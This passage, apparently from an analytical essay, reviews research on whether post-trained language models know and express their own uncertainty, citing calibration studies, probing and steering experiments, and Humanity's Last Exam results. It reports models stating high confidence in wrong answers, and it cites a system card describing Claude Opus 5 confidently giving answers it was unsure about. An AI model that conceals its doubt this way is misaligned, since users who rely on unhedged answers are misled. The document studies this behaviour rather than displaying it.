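new p_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

With two options, a temperature of 2.5 raises the odds to the power 0.4. An answer at 99% has odds of 99 to 1, and 99^0.4 is about 6.3, so its probability falls to 6.3/7.3, or about 86%.

| Probability before | Probability after, T = 2.5 |
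|---|---|
| 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

The probabilities become much less extreme. When each question has only two options, their order stays the same. With more options, the order within a question still stays the same, but answers to different questions can occasionally change places. For example, suppose two answers to different questions both have 51%. An answer with one alternative at 49% stays at about 50%, while an answer with three equally likely alternatives falls to 34%. Such changes are usually small.

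A single temperature can repair a model's calibration only if training stretched the differences between its logits by roughly the same factor everywhere. Changing the temperature doesn't reorder answers, so it could not have corrected cases where training raised a wrong answer above a right one. The success on three tests therefore suggests that most of these assistants' knowledge of their own errors survived training. Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised by the miscalibration, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not fix.

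Later models have gone through much more post-training. GPT-4o needed a higher temperature, though it was tested differently. Its probabilities were still very informative.

Some information is lost at the top of the confidence scale. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that confidence was exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions for GPT-4o and on 45.7% for the smaller GPT-4o Mini. Rescaling can't separate the wrong answers at 1.0 from the right ones, because they all have the same confidence. The loss is small if nearly all of these answers are right, and GPT-4o's ECE after recalibration was at most 4.8% on every test. But a warning would be most useful for the mistakes in this group, and the output probabilities no longer provide one.

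### Which kind of training does the damage

Post-training combines several methods, and comparisons such as GPT-4's do not separate their effects. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues separate two of them by measuring the semantic calibration of three versions of Mistral-7B. The first is the base model. The second also had supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The third is the second after further training on human-style preferences by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory that calibration comes from next-token loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses and DPO doesn't.

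DPO learns from pairs of answers, of which a judge preferred one. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant, often about 0.1. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that this loss fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another, and not the probability of the answer itself.

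Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and the starting model finds both equally likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers would settle at 70% for A and 30% for B. The DPO loss, however, is lowest when σ(β × d) = 0.7, where d is the change in the log-odds between A and B. With β at 0.1, d is about 8.5, so at that minimum the model gives A about 4,800 times the probability of B. Training usually stops well before this point, but it pushes the model in that direction even when the judges are divided.

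Xie and colleagues at Amazon also compared training methods experimentally. They trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small assistant from Alibaba, on the same data for 1,600 steps each, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO and one with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. On four classification tasks, they used the model's probability for its chosen label as its confidence. On mathematics and two versions of TriviaQA, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes", much like P(True).

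| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but the averages only partly support this. GRPO left the AUROC almost unchanged, and DPO lowered it slightly. The ECE improved in both cases, which Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. DPO lowered the AUROC most on school mathematics, from 0.773 to 0.629, but the model got only about 6% of these problems wrong, so this figure depends on few errors.

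The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures what more training does to a finished assistant, not what the original post-training did to the base model. The starting AUROC of 0.806 still shows that the assistant's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The five open models that Xie and colleagues tested had average AUROCs between 0.749 and 0.810.

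The TriviaQA results suggest that the starting model also had information that its probabilities did not show. After supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy without reference documents fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%, so it had not learned more trivia. Yet the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.829 to 0.908, and its ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050. The training data included questions about whether answers were correct, so the model had practised judging answers (a later section covers this kind of training). But 1,600 steps could hardly have taught it which trivia it knew unless it already had much of that information.

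Xie and colleagues also had the model look up documents before answering whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. For the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%. Confidence was therefore between 0.1 and 0.9 on fewer than 6% of the questions and above 0.9 on almost 70%, although only 54% of the answers were right. Even so, looking up documents for the quarter of questions with the lowest confidence gave about half of the accuracy gain from doing so for all of them. Confidence worked well for dividing the questions into two rough groups, but had lost most of its finer gradations. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change in threshold raised the share of questions with a lookup from 1.6% to 83.5%.

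### When recalibration has a cost

Post-training may also distort a model's confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to what they call preference collapse, in which a model trained on preference pairs gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the share of people who prefer it. This tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

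To work out when training can repair this, they define a* as the highest accuracy that any perfectly calibrated version of a model can have. A model with an accuracy below a* is in the calibratable regime, where it can reach an ECE of zero without becoming less accurate. A model above a* is in the non-calibratable regime, where its ECE must be greater than zero. If a* is 60%, a model with an accuracy of 70% would have to lose at least 10 points of accuracy to become perfectly calibrated.

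In the non-calibratable regime, no amount of further training can give a model both the higher accuracy and perfect calibration. This limit applies to the probabilities that the network itself produces. Replacing each confidence afterward with the model's overall accuracy always brings the ECE of its chosen answers to zero without changing any answer, but every answer then has the same confidence, as in Model A. So being in this regime does not show that a model has lost its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

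Xiao and colleagues took four preference-trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared temperature scaling with two kinds of further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The gentler kind trained the model only on the answers. The other also trained it on the text of the questions, to raise accuracy as far as possible, and penalized poor calibration.

| ECE of the chosen answer | Preference-trained | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning on answers | Fine-tuning for accuracy |
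|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error, so roughly half of the distortion was the kind of uniform stretching that Kadavath and colleagues had found. Fine-tuning on the answers reduced the error further but raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, which suggests it mainly corrected the models' confidence and taught them few new facts. Xiao and colleagues conclude that preference-trained models typically lie in the calibratable regime.

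Fine-tuning for accuracy moved the models out of that regime. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 63% to 83%, but its ECE was higher than after the gentler training. Without the calibration penalty, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor. With the penalty alone, the model was almost perfectly calibrated but only 25% accurate, no better than guessing among four options.

These results probably overstate how poorly calibrated the typical assistant is, since Xiao and colleagues chose the four models partly because their calibration was notably poor. Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was already decently calibrated in their tests. The researchers measured ECE and accuracy but not AUROC, so the experiment shows how much training can restore calibration but gives only indirect evidence on the ranking of answers. The same is true of the GPT-4 and Mistral-7B comparisons. The most direct test of the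 second premise would be to measure the same model's AUROC before and after its original post-training, which none of these experiments did.

### Reading the hidden states

Post-training could remove information about a model's errors from its output probabilities but leave it in the hidden states. Researchers look for it there with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the several thousand numbers in a hidden state h and add a constant b. The weights w define the probe's direction.

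To find the weights, Miao and Ungar used ridge regression, which minimizes

Σ_q (y_q − w·h_q − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over a set of training questions q. The target y_q was the share of 50 attempts at a question that the model got right, and the last term, with a constant λ, keeps the weights small so that the probe does not merely memorize the examples. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and the second explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence. These figures come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

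The cosine of the angle between two weight vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two probes, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer. A value this low would be expected by chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost at right angles. Still, it shows that the model's stated confidence depends little on the direction that best predicts its accuracy.

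Two perpendicular probes can still give related readings, and there may be several good directions for each quantity. Miao and Ungar therefore also found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence, and measured the angles between the two sets. The average angle was between 76° and 80°, depending on the layer, compared with 79° for random sets of the same size, so the two kinds of information were almost as separate as if they were unrelated.

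The separation depended partly on the prompt. Miao and Ungar compared the direction from the average low-confidence hidden state to the average high-confidence one with the corresponding direction for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so hidden states typical of high confidence resembled those typical of low accuracy. Miao and Ungar suggest that the model may treat signs of effort as signs of engagement, and therefore state more confidence on the problems it finds hardest.

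A probe shows only a correlation. Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does, by adding a vector to its hidden states as it writes. Miao and Ungar asked the same questions under eleven instructions that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state when the model stated less than 25% confidence from the average when it stated more than 75%. They averaged these differences across questions to get the steering vector. Each difference compares responses to the same question, so the vector should not reflect how hard the questions are. On mathematics problems, the strongest steering toward low confidence lowered the average confidence stated by the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 18%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence raised it to 86%.

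Steering vectors from the base models also worked on the assistants made from them. Under the strongest downward steering, average stated confidence fell from 88% to 11% in the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 88% to 39% in that of Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar take this as support for their view that overconfidence is a failure of readout, in assistants as well as base models. But the transferred vectors control stated confidence, and the accuracy signal lies along a different direction. The transfer shows that post-training kept the mechanism for stating high or low confidence, but it doesn't show that the information about accuracy survived.

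Miao and Ungar also linked the two signals by using a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem, then steering its stated confidence towards that estimate. The ECE of stated confidence on mathematics problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The hidden states therefore held enough information for well-calibrated statements. However, the link depended on an external probe trained with an answer key. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether larger ones have the same structure.

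### Whether assistants use the information

A probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, which would be of little help to a user who sees only the text. Abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues address this concern, and all four models in their main analyses were post-trained assistants. For GPT-4o, a 10-percentage-point rise in confidence, measured before the model had the option to abstain, lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

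The steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B provides causal evidence. The model usually abstained 28.2% of the time, but did so far more often when steered towards low confidence and far less often when steered towards high confidence. In a mediation analysis, Kumaran and colleagues attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstention to the answers and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

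One weakness of the experiment is that the steering vector may push the model directly towards or away from abstaining, as well as changing its confidence. This is because the researchers built the vector by contrasting questions on which the model's probability for its best answer was far above its probability for abstaining with questions on which the two were close. The mediation analysis does not remove this doubt, because the probability of abstaining is part of the quantity meant to explain abstention. The GPT-4o results avoid the problem, because the confidence measurements came from prompts with no option to abstain, but they are correlations. Together, the two experiments make it likely that internal confidence influences whether an assistant answers.

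They also show that GPT-4o uses its confidence rather poorly. When it had to answer all 1,000 questions, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it answered 434 and got 69.1% of those right, so skipping more than half of the questions raised its accuracy by only about 5 points. If the AUROC of its confidence was 0.90 on these questions, as it was on a separate set, keeping only the 434 most confident of its original answers would have given an accuracy of at least 81%. With 637 right and 363 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.90 allows about 23,000 pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence. If w of the top 434 answers are wrong, 203 + w right answers fall outside the top 434, which makes at least w × (203 + w) such pairs, so w can be no more than 81.

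In another experiment, the models were instructed to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence still helped to predict its choices. But it did not follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it abstained half of the time, although it should have answered.

Whether a model uses its confidence can also depend on the prompt's wording. Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained under the prompt written for GPT-4o until the threshold reached 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions even when the prompt urged caution. They left it out of their analyses, so their conclusions apply to models that abstain more readily.

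Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the calibrated probabilities, although it was worse than they were at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal representation. This agrees with Miao and Ungar's finding that a model represents information about accuracy and about stated confidence largely separately.

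### Difficulty, familiarity and the model's own errors

A signal can predict errors and influence behaviour, yet reflect only that a question looks hard or unfamiliar. Comparisons between models in earlier sections suggested that much of the information is of this general kind. However, question difficulty and familiarity do not seem to explain GPT-4o's abstentions. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of right answers over 20 attempts with the options in different orders. This measure did little to improve predictions of abstention once the analysis included confidence. Measures of the question's topic and wording, and of how easily a search could find relevant documents, were also weak predictors.

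Gemma 3 27B's hidden states gave almost no indication of how confident it would be until it had processed the answer options. If its confidence simply reflected how familiar the question was, that confidence should have been readable by the end of the question, before the options.

On these questions, Gemma's confidence strongly affected its behaviour but only weakly predicted whether its answers were right. The AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.59 from the hidden states and 0.62 from its calibrated probabilities, so the probe found no useful information about Gemma's errors that was missing from its output. When steered towards low confidence, the model answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right.

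Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe is more open to the objection. It reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model begins its solution, so it can only use information from the question. Many of the questions were mathematics problems, and Ashuach and colleagues found that in mathematics a model's own hidden states predicted its errors no better than another model's did. Miao and Ungar's probe may mostly measure how hard a problem is for models of this kind.

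That would support the second premise. Information about difficulty comes from understanding the question, which an assistant must do to answer at all, so post-training is unlikely to remove it. Information about whether a particular answer is a slip or a bluff is probably more fragile, and the experiments on post-trained models provide much less evidence about it.

### A report on Claude Opus 5

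Developers have begun to report such mismatches in their own assistants. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, describes the model's abilities and risks. Its summary reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. It also reports that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up factual claims slightly more often.

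Those last two findings are compatible if the newer model abstains less. Suppose the older model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 10. If the newer one gets 74 right and 22 wrong, and declines only 4, it is both more accurate and more often wrong. The summary does not give the figures needed to tell whether this happened.

The summary also doesn't explain how Anthropic established that the model was unsure, and what the finding means depends on the method. If the doubt appeared in the model's written reasoning before a confident final answer, the model had put its uncertainty into words and then left it out of the answer. If repeated samples gave conflicting answers, the model's output probabilities were spread out, but that wouldn't show that it used this information. A probe on its hidden states would be open to the objection about difficulty. Any of these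 would give the second premise some support, because each would mean that a heavily post-trained model still carried signs of doubt that its answers did not show. But "a surprising number" is not a rate, so we can't tell how often a confident answer from Opus 5 conceals doubt, or how many of its confident mistakes came with no detectable doubt.

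## How much confidence post-trained models express

A model's internal uncertainty helps users only if its text expresses that uncertainty. According to the third premise, it mostly doesn't, because post-trained models express high confidence whether they are right or wrong. A model sometimes gives its confidence as a number or phrase when asked how sure it is, but users and the judges in approval-based training usually have only the wording of the answer to go by.

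Researchers can ask a model for a numerical confidence along with its answer or in a follow-up message. These numbers are easy to score because a program can extract them and an answer key shows how often the answers at each level of confidence are right. The main difficulty is that some models don't give a usable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Under one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B almost never stated a readable confidence on three of the five test sets, although it usually did under other wordings.

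The confidence a model expresses without being asked takes more work to measure. A person or a second model has to note the hedges, caveats and refusals in each answer, or estimate how sure it sounds. Readers also interpret the same phrase differently, as Terranova and colleagues argue. Most of the evidence on the third premise therefore comes from asking models to state their confidence as a number.

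### Humanity's Last Exam

The starkest figures come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the data company Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The prompt asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Scale summarizes the results with a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

RMS error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

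Squaring the discrepancies gives large ones more weight in the RMS error than in the ECE. Model C from the first section, for example, has an ECE of 0.27 and an RMS error of 0.35.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports that the models in the original publication had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. A model gets a result like that by stating about 90% confidence in answers that are nearly all wrong.

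Scale's selection of questions makes these early figures look worse than they should. Experts submitted more than 70,000 questions, and Scale kept for human review only the roughly 13,000 that several leading models answered incorrectly. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers with 80% confidence should get about 20 wrong. On an exam containing only those 20 questions, it would be 80% confident and always wrong. The effect should be weaker for later models, which weren't used to select the questions. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partially replicated this finding. The Center for AI Safety has since released a corrected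 version of the exam.

OpenAI's o3 was an early exception to the pattern. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The paper also recomputed the error after replacing each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random numbers |
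|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Three of the models would have done much better by stating random confidence levels. The fourth, o3, did about as well as random numbers would have, and its stated confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole scale. Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between its confidence and its accuracy. Expressed confidence is therefore not always high, but o3's lower numbers would not have helped a reader find its wrong answers.

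On GSM8K, a test of easy school mathematics, o3 got 96.7% of the questions right but stated an average confidence of 84%, so it was underconfident. When the prompt also asked it to explain its confidence, the average rose to 90% and the calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, even though o3 never gave the explanation. o3 was still more confident on GSM8K than on the hard test.

Calibration errors on the leaderboard have fallen a good deal since then. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. The page now lists a model with 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39%. Models may be no less confident than before, because the error also falls when accuracy rises and confidence stays the same. For the four models above, accuracy plus calibration error comes within three points of the average stated confidence,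 so the sum gives a rough estimate of that confidence for other models. Scale Labs lists 53 models with a calibration error, and their averages are as follows.

| Accuracy on HLE | Models | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9% | 86.2% |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5% | 78.9% |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5% | 85.7% |

By this estimate, the most accurate models state about as much confidence as the least accurate ones, and nearly all of the difference in calibration error between the two groups comes from accuracy. Stated confidence varies a lot between individual models. It is about 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 91% for Kimi K2.5. The model ranked second on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%, so it probably states about 67% confidence on average. It is still overconfident, but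 much less so than the models ranked near it.

### Small models on hard and easy questions

The HLE results compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, but not with the probabilities the same model assigns to its answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured both kinds of confidence on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They used the model's probability for its chosen letter as the internal measure, then asked the model in a follow-up message for the probability that its answer was correct. The table gives the results for their five main models, all instruction-tuned.

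| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.286 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.358 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.416 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 | 0.540 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.582 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy in every model. Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest case. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.085, so they can't have averaged more than about 31%, which is appropriate for a model that is mostly guessing. The confidence it stated for the same answers averaged more than 80%. Gemma-3-4B has the table's smallest difference between token probabilities and stated confidence, but only because its token probabilities were also badly inflated. Its stated confidence was the worst calibrated of the five models.

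The finding held under a second wording that asked for a percentage, with a shift of less than 0.10 in four of the five models. It did not hold on easier tasks (film reviews, news topics, pairs of sentences and school science), where the difference between the two ECEs was typically near zero or negative. High stated confidence does little harm to calibration where a model is usually right, but these models do not lower their stated confidence much when the questions become too hard for them.

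*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports results for one small assistant, Gemma 3 4B, on trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, hardly better than chance. The spread of its probabilities over the first token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on a middle layer had 0.837, so this model fits the third premise almost perfectly.

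### Assistants that state better numbers

The best-known evidence against the premise concerns larger assistants. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. Several of these models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers used agreement among ten sampled answers as the model's own probability. They compared this with the confidence the model stated when it gave a single guess, and with the confidence it stated in its best guess after listing four guesses.

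| Average ECE on the three test sets | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average of squared distances, so these values are best compared only with each other. Simply asking the model to state its confidence as a number did better than measuring agreement among its sampled answers in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test set, though often only slightly. Most of the improvement came from making the model list alternatives first, a technique borrowed from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they consider the opposite.

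Listing alternatives seems to have lowered the models' stated confidence more than it improved how well that confidence ranked their answers. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions on which it was most confident, averaged over all possible cut-offs. With four guesses instead of one, this measure fell in nine of the 15 combinations and rose in five.

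The researchers also had the models express confidence in phrases, chosen from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted each phrase to a probability in two ways. The first used a survey of what 123 people took the phrases to mean. The second used the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions, so if 40% of the answers marked "Likely" were right, "Likely" counted as 40%. On TruthfulQA, the second method's ECE was less than half the first's for all five models, and for GPT-4 it fell from 0.241 to 0.082. The phrases would therefore mislead people who read them in the ordinary way, as Model C's numbers would.

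The comparison also favoured stated confidence, because post-training may have damaged the token probabilities. Tian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback generally made Llama 2 70B's token probabilities worse on both ECE and the measure of selective accuracy. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be much too high. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's single-guess confidence had an ECE of 0.350.

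### Newer models and forecasting

Some models released in 2026 do better, at least on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* tested whether models could tell photographs of people from AI-generated ones. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick was the worst, with an average stated confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. The leading models of July 2026 were nearly calibrated, and the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.1 points above its accuracy. But even in the July models, confidence was at most 12.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it was a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

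GPT-5.6 Sol gave quite different results in other studies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six laboratories, it stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all of its answers, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. The audited models routinely stated confidence of 90% or more but were right far less often. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gave the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and asked which ones it could resolve. The model substantially overestimated its chances, but its estimates helped identify the more promising conjectures. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is reliable in general.

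Reasoning before answering has had mixed effects on the calibration of stated confidence, even though it gives the model more evidence about its answer by the time it rates it. Tian and colleagues found no benefit from asking older assistants to think step by step, and o1 and o3-mini stated more than 90% confidence on HLE after long chains of thought. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, reports that calibration generally improved with reasoning effort and model size, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

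*ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. Two models beat the human tester. Several others had reasonable accuracy but did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states suitable odds. For example, on questions with four options, a random guesser who always states 25% has a Brier score of about 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 100% gets a worse score of 0.30.

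Agents that work through many steps get more chances to revise their confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) followed an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as it searched the web for answers to difficult questions. Its average stated confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, but it succeeded on only 31% of the questions. The final ECE of 0.342 equals the difference between average confidence and success rate, which is possible only if the agent was never underconfident at any level of confidence it stated.

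Forecasting provides a counterexample. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the best AI bots statistically tied with professional forecasters when their probabilities were scored. Systematic overconfidence as large as in the HLE results would have made the bots' scores much worse, so language models can evidently produce good probabilities as part of a system built to do so. The comparison is weaker evidence about an ordinary assistant's replies, because it covers only the best bots.

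### Why the results conflict

Studies that compare stated confidence with internal confidence disagree partly because they measure internal confidence differently. Tian and colleagues used agreement among samples, while Karmakar and Chatterjee used the probability of one letter. Their models and questions also differed. Kim and Kang removed most of these differences by obtaining both signals for the same answers. They used Tian and colleagues' prompt to have models state a probability along with each answer, then measured the token probability of that same answer after different prompts.

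Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 when measured after a bare question, so stated confidence looked clearly better at 0.702. When measured after the prompt that had actually produced the answer, token probabilities reached 0.757 and looked better than stated confidence. The change favored token probabilities in all 20 combinations of model and test set. In eight of them, Kim and Kang found a statistically significant switch in which signal was better.

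This change barely affects the ECE, which was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt. The token probabilities were mostly too low in the first case and too high in the second, but their average distance from accuracy was nearly the same.

Most of the shift comes from the instruction in the prompt. When Kim and Kang replaced the plain question with a request for only a short guess, stated confidence went from a higher AUROC than the token probabilities to a slightly lower one, even though neither prompt mentioned confidence. If a prompt leads a model to answer in a full sentence, the model gives a low probability to "Paris" alone, whether or not Paris is correct. Another error is to score the answer in the answer key instead of the answer the model gave, which lowered the average token probability by 0.458 with the original prompt.

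Stated confidence also seems to depend heavily on how familiar an answer looks, at least in the models Kim and Kang tested. They replaced a model's own answer with other answers and had it write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, about twice the 0.056 gap between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one from another model. The correct answer got no more confidence than the plausible wrong one in 68% of the pairs. When the model's original answer was wrong, it gave that answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

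The MMLU-Pro results hold up fairly well against this criticism. When Kim and Kang's models chose a letter from a list, changing the context changed the difference in ECE by 0.057 or less in four of the five models, far less than the gaps of 0.286 to 0.582 in the audit. However, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that rescaling the probabilities of the option letters to add up to 1 changed the token ECE by 0.149 on average. That is enough to alter the size of a gap, but on average too little to close even the narrowest one.

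The third premise is about how stated confidence compares with accuracy, and none of these choices affects that comparison. The studies mostly agree on it. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy in all 15 combinations outside TruthfulQA when they counted only exact matches as correct. Their disagreement with earlier work is about how much better the model's internal confidence is.

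### Assurance that nobody asked for

Ordinary answers don't include a numerical confidence level, and there is much less evidence about them. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published a test of chatbots. Its staff asked the same questions every day for ten weeks and manually annotated repeated answers to 22 of them, which ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report by TRT Haber, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

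Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* judged chatbots' answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limitations, and timeliness included whether it recognized that its knowledge might be out of date. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when an accurate answer needed the caveat that the rules differ between its four nations.

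Such answers sound more certain than they should, and a user who relies on one may apply the wrong rule to a benefit or a vote. They are weaker evidence that the model was internally uncertain. A chatbot that leaves out the Scottish rule may have assigned its answer a high probability because it treated the question as being about England. In that case its internal confidence was also misplaced, and reporting it would not have warned the user. Full Fact did not examine the models' internals, and its transparency criterion combines uncertainty with sourcing and the separation of fact from opinion, so its results can't show how often models write confidently despite internal uncertainty.

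Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 gave confident answers it was unsure about is more relevant, though Anthropic did not report how often this happened. Models may also overstate their confidence more in ordinary prose than when asked for a number. A model asked for a number can give 60% without changing its answer, but in prose it has to add a hedge or decline to answer to show doubt, and readers will usually take an unhedged sentence as a claim to know. This remains a plausible guess because no study here compared the two in the same models.

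### Usually too high

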